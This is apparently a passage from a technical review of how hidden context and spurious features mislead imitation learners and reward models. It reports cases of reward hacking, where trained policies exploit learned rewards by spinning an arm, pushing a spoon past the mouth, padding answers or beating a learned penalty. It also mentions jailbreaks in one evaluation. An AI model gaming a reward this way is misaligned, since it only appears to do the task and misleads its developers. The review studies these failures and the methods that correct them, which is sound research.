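Swamy and colleagues connect the two errors in the opposite direction. They treat missing context as one reason a model may be unable to represent the expert's rule. The imitator then makes early mistakes, which lead to histories the expert would not have produced. This explains why on-policy data can fix latching whether or not a variable is hidden. But when a variable is hidden, the imitator also needs a way to observe its effects, so the two errors still require different fixes.

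Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, call hidden confounders a problem "orthogonal" to causal confusion. In their setting, the imitator can see the context when it acts, but the expert's recordings omit it. Suppose a recommender serves readers who like sport and readers who like politics, and 70% of the recorded recommendations are sports articles. If the expert always treated members of a group alike, an imitator that knows 70% of the recorded readers liked sport can infer that the expert gave each group what it wanted, and can learn the best policy. If the imitator doesn't know the proportions, the same records could also come from a population in which 70% liked politics and the expert sent each group the articles the other wanted. An imitator that adopted this interpretation would give every reader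 the wrong article.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen when the context does not affect how states change and its distribution may differ between the recordings and use. But if the reward does not depend on the context, every policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of states and actions is optimal, as long as the recordings cover all the contexts met in use. They tested the harmful case with 100 demonstrations in a simulated recommender system. When the distribution of users stayed the same, imitation achieved the best possible score. As the distribution moved towards a mirror image of the original, the policy became catastrophic, even though it still did well on the imitation objective. Access to the true reward made the demonstrations useful again.

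### A hidden variable can create a misleading cue

The two causes are orthogonal, but both can operate in one system. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a four-legged robot that has to cross a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on the robot's direction and the wind. In the demonstrations, the compass helps predict when the expert turns. When the wind pattern changes, an imitator that relies on the compass turns into walls. The compass is a nuisance variable, but an imitator may rely on it because it can't observe the robot's true direction.

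Tagor and colleagues use the test for sequences of actions to exclude the compass. Applying it to a task with a thousand steps would be impractical, so they analyse a short window and reuse the result throughout the task. This is valid if hidden influences last only a few steps and the causal structure stays the same. They also tested a simulated humanoid, with a vibration sensor that responds to earth tremors in place of the compass. The table gives success rates:

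| Task | Expert | Cloning with the misleading sensor | Cloning without it | Best method without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Excluding the sensor clearly helped in the first three tasks, but success rates in the last were too low and uncertain to show which method was better. Three imitation algorithms more advanced than cloning did no better than cloning when they used the sensor. Policies with and without the sensor performed almost equally well while the wind or tremors followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

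The method requires a correct causal graph in advance. The imitator can't observe which way the robot is facing, so the conditions for exact imitation fail. The policy still works because position, speed and joint angles provide enough information for navigation.

### Choosing what the expert may use

Engineers who control the expert can reduce the mismatch by giving the expert less information. In driving simulators, the expert often has the exact state of the simulated world, while the student must drive from sensor data. *LEAD* (2025) restricts the expert's inputs so that its actions depend less on things outside the student's view, or on measurements too precise for the student's sensors. The aim is demonstrations that the student can follow, even if the expert drives less well.

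A similar mismatch arises in on-policy self-distillation, a way of training language models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews its use for mathematical reasoning. A student model writes a solution to a problem. The teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution. At each point in the student's text, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token, or word fragment, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

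In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) calculate what the student can learn from this. Let Z be what the student sees, R the reference solution and A the teacher's next token. The best student averages the teacher's probabilities over the reference solutions that are plausible given Z. Its remaining loss, which training cannot remove, is I(A; R | Z), the information R gives about A beyond what Z already gives. The same formula applies to the silent driving video. If the expert brakes exactly when a horn sounds, which happens in 3% of otherwise identical frames, the loss cannot fall below about 0.19 bits per frame.

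To find out where the teacher's extra information matters, Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's solutions partway and had the teacher and the student each continue from the same point. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the right answer in 77% of continuations from failed attempts, and the student in 37%. From successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%. Yet about 70% of the solutions used in standard training never reached a correct answer.

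Hossain and colleagues therefore trained only on solutions with correct final answers, and replaced the reference solution with another of the model's own attempts. At three model sizes, the average gain over the starting model was between 3.2 and 3.8 percentage points. The standard method's gain fell from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest, which had 8 billion parameters. Robert and Qader give two reasons to be cautious about such figures. A typical competition benchmark has only thirty questions, and even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models. Hossain and colleagues tested only Qwen models.

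This approach is consistent with DAgger, despite seeming to contradict it. DAgger improves a learner by collecting corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, but its guarantee depends on the learner being able to reproduce those corrections from what it observes. Here the teacher's corrections to failed attempts often depend on a solution the student will not have.

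## Why do reward models with high test accuracy reward the wrong thing?

An imitator without a microphone cannot learn when to brake for a horn because it lacks the necessary information. A reward model can go wrong even when its data are complete. The model learns from comparisons of recorded behaviour, but a policy then searches for whatever behaviour the model scores highest, which may look nothing like the recordings. Tien and colleagues studied this problem under favourable conditions, with many comparisons, error-free labels and every variable that the true reward depends on.

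### Three robot tasks

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the known true reward and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which gave 324 runs of varied quality. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of runs. A small neural network learned a reward from these labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on that learned reward.

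| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that, in all three tasks, the first policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy that did the task, so the learned reward ranked the worse behaviour first. This rules out a failure of the optimiser, because if training had failed to find good behaviour, the first policy would have a low score on the learned reward.

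A reward model can have high test accuracy and still reward the wrong thing because the test pairs came from the same partly random expert as the training pairs. The model can sort most of that expert's runs correctly by telling careful movement from flailing. Optimisation produces different kinds of runs, which the test doesn't cover.

More comparisons of the same kind helped in some tasks but not others. As their number rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%, but in Itch Scratching it never passed 1.3%. In Reacher, the success rate rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, while the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. More data did correct the learned reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on one recorded variable, its forward speed.

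### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and on how much force the arm uses. The reward model also received nuisance variables, including each joint's turning speed. In the recordings, faster turning was associated with slightly higher reward, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy trained on this reward model folded its arm and spun.

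A small weight can do this much damage because a policy can push a variable far outside its recorded range. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.01 times the speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 10, speed changes the difference between two scores by at most 0.1, which will seldom change which one is higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 500 gains 5 points, which more than offsets the 1 point it loses by staying one unit from the target. The reward model in the experiment had correctly ranked a folded, still arm below a successful reach, but training on the recordings did not ensure that it would score a folded arm correctly when the arm spun very fast.

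In Feeding, the model used a relevant variable in the wrong way. Let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows, but the learned reward fell as d grew. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where d and |d| are equal. They differ behind the mouth. At d = −10, a reward of −|d| is −10, but a reward of −d is +10. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the mouth and on past it.

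This difference explains why deleting nuisance variables helped in Reacher, almost in proportion to the number removed, but not in Feeding. In Feeding, the reward model could have learned that the reward falls again behind the head only from recordings with the spoon there.

Itch Scratching was harder still. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, at a point some distance from the previous contact, without pressing too hard. The reward model received all the variables needed to detect one, but it still failed after Tien and colleagues removed the nuisance variables and tried more data and larger networks. Performance improved sharply once they added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. A program could compute that input from the others, so adding an input can sometimes fix an error even when the data already contain all the relevant information.

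A larger reward model can make the problem harder to detect. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on situations like those in the comparisons (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on situations that arose during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

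### A penalty for leaving the training data

Tien and colleagues tested whether penalising a policy for leaving the recorded situations would help. They trained a classifier to distinguish states in the reward model's training data from states that arose during reinforcement learning, used its output to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance became even worse.

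Their explanation is that the policy could exploit the penalty too, because it was also a learned function. They trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it, so the policy could find unfamiliar states that the classifier wrongly labelled as familiar. RLHF for language models usually avoids this weakness, because engineers can compute the divergence from the probabilities that the policy and its starting model give to each output. Penalising this divergence limits how far optimisation goes, but the reward model still rewards the wrong features.

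### Long answers

In language models, the best-known counterpart of the spinning arm is the padded answer. In *A Long Way To Go*, an early study of the problem, Singhal and colleagues found that learned scores could rise substantially just because answers got longer. A reward model can easily pick up the correlation between length and preference. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of comparisons, a model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer answer.

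Engineers who know that a reward model favors length can target that bias. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it, and uses the second as the quality score. Other methods subtract a penalty for length. But Liu and colleagues note that policies also exploit bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock openings, and engineers can't list every such feature in advance.

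The direction of length bias can also vary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer mathematical solutions. A length penalty designed for chat would have made this bias worse.

### Two features that both matter

A correlation between two features can mislead a reward model even when both features affect the true reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of answers. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two features from set to set. The reward models received a fixed language model's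 representation of the text, but not the two scores.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

In the second test, one answer in each pair was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Only such conflicting pairs show how much each feature counts, because an answer that is better on both wins whatever the weights are. If the differences between answers in truthfulness and instruction-following are normally distributed with correlation ρ, conflicting pairs make up a share 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of the data. This share is 50% when ρ is 0 and 14% when ρ is 0.9.

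The gap of 4.8 points at zero correlation suggests that conflicting pairs are harder even without the correlation. The correlation accounts for the further fall in accuracy on these pairs from 64.5% to 57.8%, which barely shows up in the ordinary test. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so an engineer using that dataset would get results close to those in the third column. The model needs more pairs in which the two features conflict. Deleting one of the features would not help, because both belong in the reward.

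### Borrowed answers

Liu and colleagues create informative pairs without asking anyone for new judgements. They call the features that depend only on the answers, such as length and format, artifacts. When artifacts and quality are perfectly correlated, they prove, the comparisons cannot show which of the two causes the preference, as in the earlier example of length and thoroughness. Their method breaks the correlation by moving answers between prompts:

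1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and borrow the four answers from two other random examples.
2. Keep the human label for the original pair.
3. In every pair with one original and one borrowed answer, label the original as the winner, because the borrowed one answers a different question.
4. In every pair of borrowed answers, label a tie.

Each prompt now supplies 15 labelled pairs instead of one. Suppose that most preferred answers contain bold type. A model that rewards bold type will get some of the tied pairs wrong, because one answer is bold and the other is plain. It will also get a mixed pair wrong when the original answer is plain and the borrowed one is bold, because the original is labelled as better.

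With this method, a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter language model, improved from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons. Policies trained with the reward model improved more. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models (2025)* also found this kind of augmentation effective. It says that combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble slows the exploitation of reward models but doesn't prevent it.

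The method doesn't require anyone to name the artifacts, but it assumes that anything independent of the prompt is irrelevant. That assumption can fail in two ways. Clear writing is good whatever the question, yet the method treats a clear borrowed answer and a muddled one as tied. Flattery that consists of agreeing with the user's stated opinion depends on the prompt, so borrowed answers don't contain it, and the ties don't train the model to ignore it.

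### Answers rewritten one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add training pairs that teach the reward model which qualities should count. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version as the winner.

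These pairs alone could still teach the model to reward length, because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore presents the same two answers again with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The answers still differ in length, but clarity doesn't help when neither addresses the question, so the model learns not to reward length. Crome then keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

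Srivastava and colleagues report gains on RewardBench of up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning. The paper lists the maximum average gain as 5.4% in some places and 4.5% in another. They also used the reward model to pick the best of N answers. This test gets harder as N grows, because unusual answers with undeservedly high scores are more likely to appear. Crome kept its advantage at larger N.

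Crome relies on a language model to list the relevant features, though it doesn't need a list of the spurious ones. The rewritten pairs won't teach the reward model about any relevant quality missing from the list, and if the list includes an impressive tone, they will teach it to reward tone.

### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, leaves the comparisons as they are and changes the network. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h. An encoder divides the information in h between a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. The rest of the training works as follows:

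- The reward is a weighted sum of the causal part alone.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess the preferred answer from the non-causal part. Training adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, to make this guess fail.
- A decoder has to reconstruct h from both parts, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
- Penalties limit how much information each part can carry.

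This may not separate length from quality. If length predicts the labels, making the adversary fail removes length from the non-causal part, but the encoder could keep it in the causal part. Only the limit on the causal part's information discourages this. The theorem mentioned earlier gives a firmer basis for expecting separation, but it requires environments in which the spurious features vary.

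In experiments, CausalRM's scores nevertheless varied less with length than those of two other methods. When preferred mathematical solutions were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the average score across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for another method designed to target length. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

They also planted a false cue in dialogue data by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, exactly one answer has the phrase in 68% of pairs, and that answer is the preferred one in 94% of those pairs. In the test, preferred and rejected answers had the phrase equally often. Planting the cue lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. Two methods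 that were given the phrase as a known artifact reached 66.7% and 67.1%. A fixed phrase is much simpler than real flattery, though, so this experiment tests planted cues in general rather than flattery in particular.

The same experiments show how little test accuracy can reveal about the policy that results. The researchers compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and with two earlier methods. GoalRM trains the representation to distinguish good from bad solutions, and InfoRM limits how much information the reward model keeps. The table gives averages over two mathematics benchmarks:

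| Reward model | Accuracy on test comparisons | Correct answers by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM scored less than two points below the ordinary reward model on test comparisons, but the policy trained with it ended up far worse than the starting model. During training, the policy increasingly wrote incomplete solutions that lacked a final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward stayed high. All these models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems.

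CausalRM needs no advance knowledge of which features are spurious, but changing the network cannot make up for missing training examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with a similar adversary. Their reward models received a label for whether each judge cared about helpfulness or harmlessness, and the training data paired each concern mostly or entirely with its own type of prompt. When 90% of the examples matched in this way, adding the adversary raised accuracy on mismatched examples from 56.3% to 58.9%. When all of them matched, every model scored below 55%, and the one with the adversary did slightly worse than the simplest.

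### Asking for reasons

A comparison carries at most one bit of information. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask the judge to give a reason along with each choice. In their example, a person always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The choices alone could reflect a preference for size or for red, but the reason "because the box is larger" shows that the preference is for size.

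Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a robot's run as a vector φ. A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector τ. The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Each part contributes to the reward through its product with τ. Training requires the first contribution, φ∥·τ, to explain the person's choice by itself. In the strict version, the second contribution must be equal for the two runs. A looser version only requires the first contribution to differ more between the runs than the second does. A further penalty stops the first part from accounting for the whole reward.

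Hwang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. They then swapped the colours. With camera images as input, the reward models ranked this share of pairs correctly:

| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
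| Separate model for each task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| One model for all tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Before the swap, all the models ranked at least 83% of pairs correctly. In the first row, accuracy on picking and pulling is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so those models had learned to rely on colour. Part of the improvement in the second row probably came from mixing tasks, because the combined data included large cubes of both colours. Adding reasons improved accuracy further, especially with the projection.

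ReCouPLe's advantage was smaller when the models received measurements such as positions instead of images. With these inputs, it did worse than the shared model without reasons in the pulling task, ranking 86.0% of pairs correctly against 90.7%. The method can work with few reasons. In a version with two tasks, a model with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs scored 78.3% on picking after the swap, compared with 82.0% when it had all the reasons. An ordinary single-task model without reasons scored 54.0%.

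The judge has to know and state what mattered, but nobody has to anticipate that colour might be a distraction. In these experiments, a program wrote the reasons, which were always relevant. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. A sincere but mistaken reason would be worse than none, because training would tie the reward to the wrong feature.

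### Choosing which behaviour to compare

The remaining approach is to collect more informative comparisons. Tien and colleagues made a first attempt at this over 50 rounds. In each round, they compared ten runs from the latest policy with each other and with the older runs, then continued training both the reward model and the policy. This on-policy data should have exposed behaviour such as spinning. Yet the policy still performed poorly, while the learned reward's test error remained very low.

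Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, choose more carefully, from a fixed set of recorded runs. Some of their small grid-world tasks contain a neat false cue. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs end with the agent standing at the goal, so still water predicts success, although the water settles wherever the agent stops. Their algorithm, IMPEC, keeps a list of runs in order of preference and extends it as follows:

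1. Train a reward network that represents uncertainty about its own weights, and draw ten versions of it.
2. Find the run whose place in the list would tell most about the weights, which is roughly the run whose place the ten versions disagree about most.
3. Ask the person to compare this run with others in the list until its place is clear.
4. Infer its comparison with every other run in the list, add these to the training data, and repeat.

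Because of the inference, placing a run in a list of 30 yields 30 comparisons from about five questions, if each question halves the remaining possibilities.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, though every method did badly on one of them. The difference came mostly from how often training failed completely. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, which is suggestive but weak evidence (p = 0.082). A method that chose informative pairs but kept no ordered list also failed six times, so active selection was not enough by itself. On a task with lava to avoid, the ordinary method became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 comparisons, five times as many questions as IMPEC used.

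IMPEC doesn't require knowing which features are spurious, but it needs reliable answers, because one mistake can put a run in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in the answers low in their tests. The recordings must also include cases where the spurious feature appears without the goal being reached. If the agent never stops away from the goal in any recorded run, no choice of questions can show that still water is worthless.

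## What does a reward model learn when the labels depend on something it is not shown?

The robot in the Feeding task earns its true reward partly for what happens to the food, such as how much reaches the person's mouth and how much lands on the floor. Tien and colleagues ran a version in which the preference labels still took the food into account, but the reward model could not see it. The second and third policies in the table had the same restricted view:

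| Reward used to train the policy | Success rate | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with the food visible | 97.3% | 126.1 |
| Learned, with the food hidden | 4.0% | −120.8 |
| True reward, with the food hidden from the policy | 99.0% | 128.9 |

The third row shows that a robot can feed someone without seeing the food, as long as its reward is right. So when the policy in the second row learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, the fault was in the reward model, which lacked the information to judge a run. An imitator that cannot hear a horn has a different problem, because it lacks information it needs to act. The 97.3% in the first row is higher than the 60.3% in the earlier Feeding experiment, apparently because this comparison used a larger reward network.

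With the food hidden, the reward model gave extra weight to two components of the robot's movement commands and to one of its joint angles, which has no effect on the true reward. This is the same omitted-variable bias as in the citation example. Some arm positions probably tip the spoon, so they would help predict which recorded runs spilled food. They add little to the predictions of a model that is given information about the food.

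The error was measurable before any policy training. On situations like those in the comparisons, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards was 0.684 when the food was hidden and 0.165 when it was visible. But engineers can seldom use this distance as a warning, because computing it requires the true reward.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects the preference labels but is not an input to the reward model. An invented fact that the judge missed is not hidden context, because it did not affect the label.

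The definition of hidden context covers more than missing sensors. When a company pools labels from many people, hidden context includes each person's identity and the instruction they followed, if some were asked to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Even a passing lapse of judgement counts, since the model has no record of it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Low-income students then miss information they may need to afford college, while the majority are spared only a small annoyance.

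### Borda count

Suppose 80% of users value option b at 1 and option a at 0, while the other 20% value a at 10 and b at 0. The average utility of a is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and that of b is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But if each user chooses the option they value more, b wins 80% of the comparisons.

An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of beating an option picked at random from the full list. A comparison with itself counts as one half:

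BC(a) = (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35

BC(b) = (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each option any score. The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry fit. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every option i,

Σⱼ 1/[1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))] = Σⱼ P(i preferred to j)

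The right side is the Borda count of i multiplied by the number of options. The left side is the same increasing function of r(i) for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. (The theorem adds a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists, but the argument still holds.) In the example, b scores ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points higher than a, so a policy that maximises the score will always offer b.

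More comparisons would not help. If the minority valued a at 2 instead of 10, every choice would stay the same, but expected utility would favour b by 0.8 to 0.4. No method could distinguish these two populations from their choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for users who always choose what they value more. Noisy choices contain some information about strength of preference, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that anonymous comparisons still cannot, in general, reveal the ranking by average reward.

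Under mild conditions, hidden context is harmless if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, because the learned ranking then matches expected utility. The Pell Grant breaks the same-distribution condition because its value varies far more between users than the value of other content does.

Expected utility may not be the right standard, because it assumes that one person's 10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale, which nobody can check from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that a Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, because this can move the result towards the option they want.

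### Compromises that depend on the list of options

With only two options, the Borda count follows the majority. With three, it can favour an option that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who rate summaries by length:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
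| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but narrowly win the Borda count, because two of the three groups mildly prefer them in any comparison.

The winner can also depend on which options the engineers chose to compare. Suppose one group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset and the other two share the rest equally, the second answer also ranks first in the learned ranking. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer ranks first instead, although nobody's preferences have changed.

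Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain where this sensitivity comes from. They prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the observed ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If some set of scores fits every pair, the weights don't matter. When the data mixes people with different tastes, there is generally no such set, so the weights determine which pairs training fits best.

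Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to see how often this might matter in practice. For 306 of them, changing how often each answer served as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. The proportions may differ for chatbot answers, since these rewards were estimated from opinion surveys.

### Learning a distribution of scores

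The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people disagree about an answer for reasons that do not appear in its text, a larger σ makes the predictions less confident and fits the labels better. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. In both versions, the spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows.

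The spread also gives a measure of how much the reward model is missing:

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[σ²])

The first term is how much the mean score varies between answers, and the second is the average spread of scores within an answer. An r² of 1 would mean the visible text accounts for all the variation in scores.

One test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged about half of its pairs by which answer was more helpful and the rest by which was less harmful. A model trained on all the pairs is not shown which instruction applied. The first version of the model gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The second gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the instructions lowered r² in both versions, but 0.53 was the first version's result on the combined labels and the second's on the harmlessness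 labels alone. An engineer therefore couldn't treat a single r² as proof of hidden context without a comparison from the same kind of model.

The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
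|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, second version | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of each answer's distribution. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, because one set of raters would like it and the other would not, so its cautious score is low. Without this caution, the distributional model did worse than the standard one. These figures are for reward models ranking existing answers, so they don't show how a policy would behave after training against the cautious score. Tien and colleagues found that a learned penalty could itself be exploited during policy training.

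### Noise, lasting disagreement and no opinion

A wide distribution does not reveal why people disagreed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot settle this. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. At least three situations would produce that split:

| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would decline to choose |
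|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The situations call for different responses. An engineer might average the labels where people waver, personalise the system where they fall into two camps, and ask for clarification where nobody has a preference. But ordinary preference data contain only the first column of percentages.

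Asking the same person twice supplies the second column, and letting people decline supplies the third. The gap between the first two columns equals half the variance, across people, of their average answer (scored +1 for one option and −1 for the other). Saravanan and colleagues show that both additions are necessary to separate the three quantities in general. They tested the method only on synthetic data built to match the theory. The method also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first once their underlying preference is fixed. If people remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency, wavering would look like firm disagreement.

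### Goals that shape both prompts and ratings

A hidden variable can affect which answers a person sees as well as how they judge them, as expertise did in the earlier example of medical experts who like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this kind of confounding in the experiment where they tried an adversary, using an extended version of HH-RLHF. In the original data, people concerned with helpfulness mostly judged ordinary requests, and people concerned with harmlessness judged attempts to provoke harmful answers. The extended version adds synthetic labels so that each pair of answers has a verdict under both goals.

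They trained reward models on sets of 30,000 examples in which the judge's goal matched the type of prompt between 50% and 100% of the time. At 50%, the goal and the prompt type are unrelated. The simplest model received the goal as an extra input. The most elaborate had a separate output for each goal as well as the adversary. The table gives accuracy on new pairs:

| Goal matches prompt type in training | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
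|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model, mismatched test pairs | 60.0% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Simplest model, matched test pairs | 60.9% | 62.5% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs | 63.7% | 62.3% | 58.9% | 53.5% |
| Adversarial model, matched test pairs | 66.3% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 68.4% |

As the goal and the prompt type became more strongly correlated, the reward model's accuracy rose on matched pairs, which make up most of an ordinary test. Its accuracy on mismatched pairs fell until it was not far above chance.

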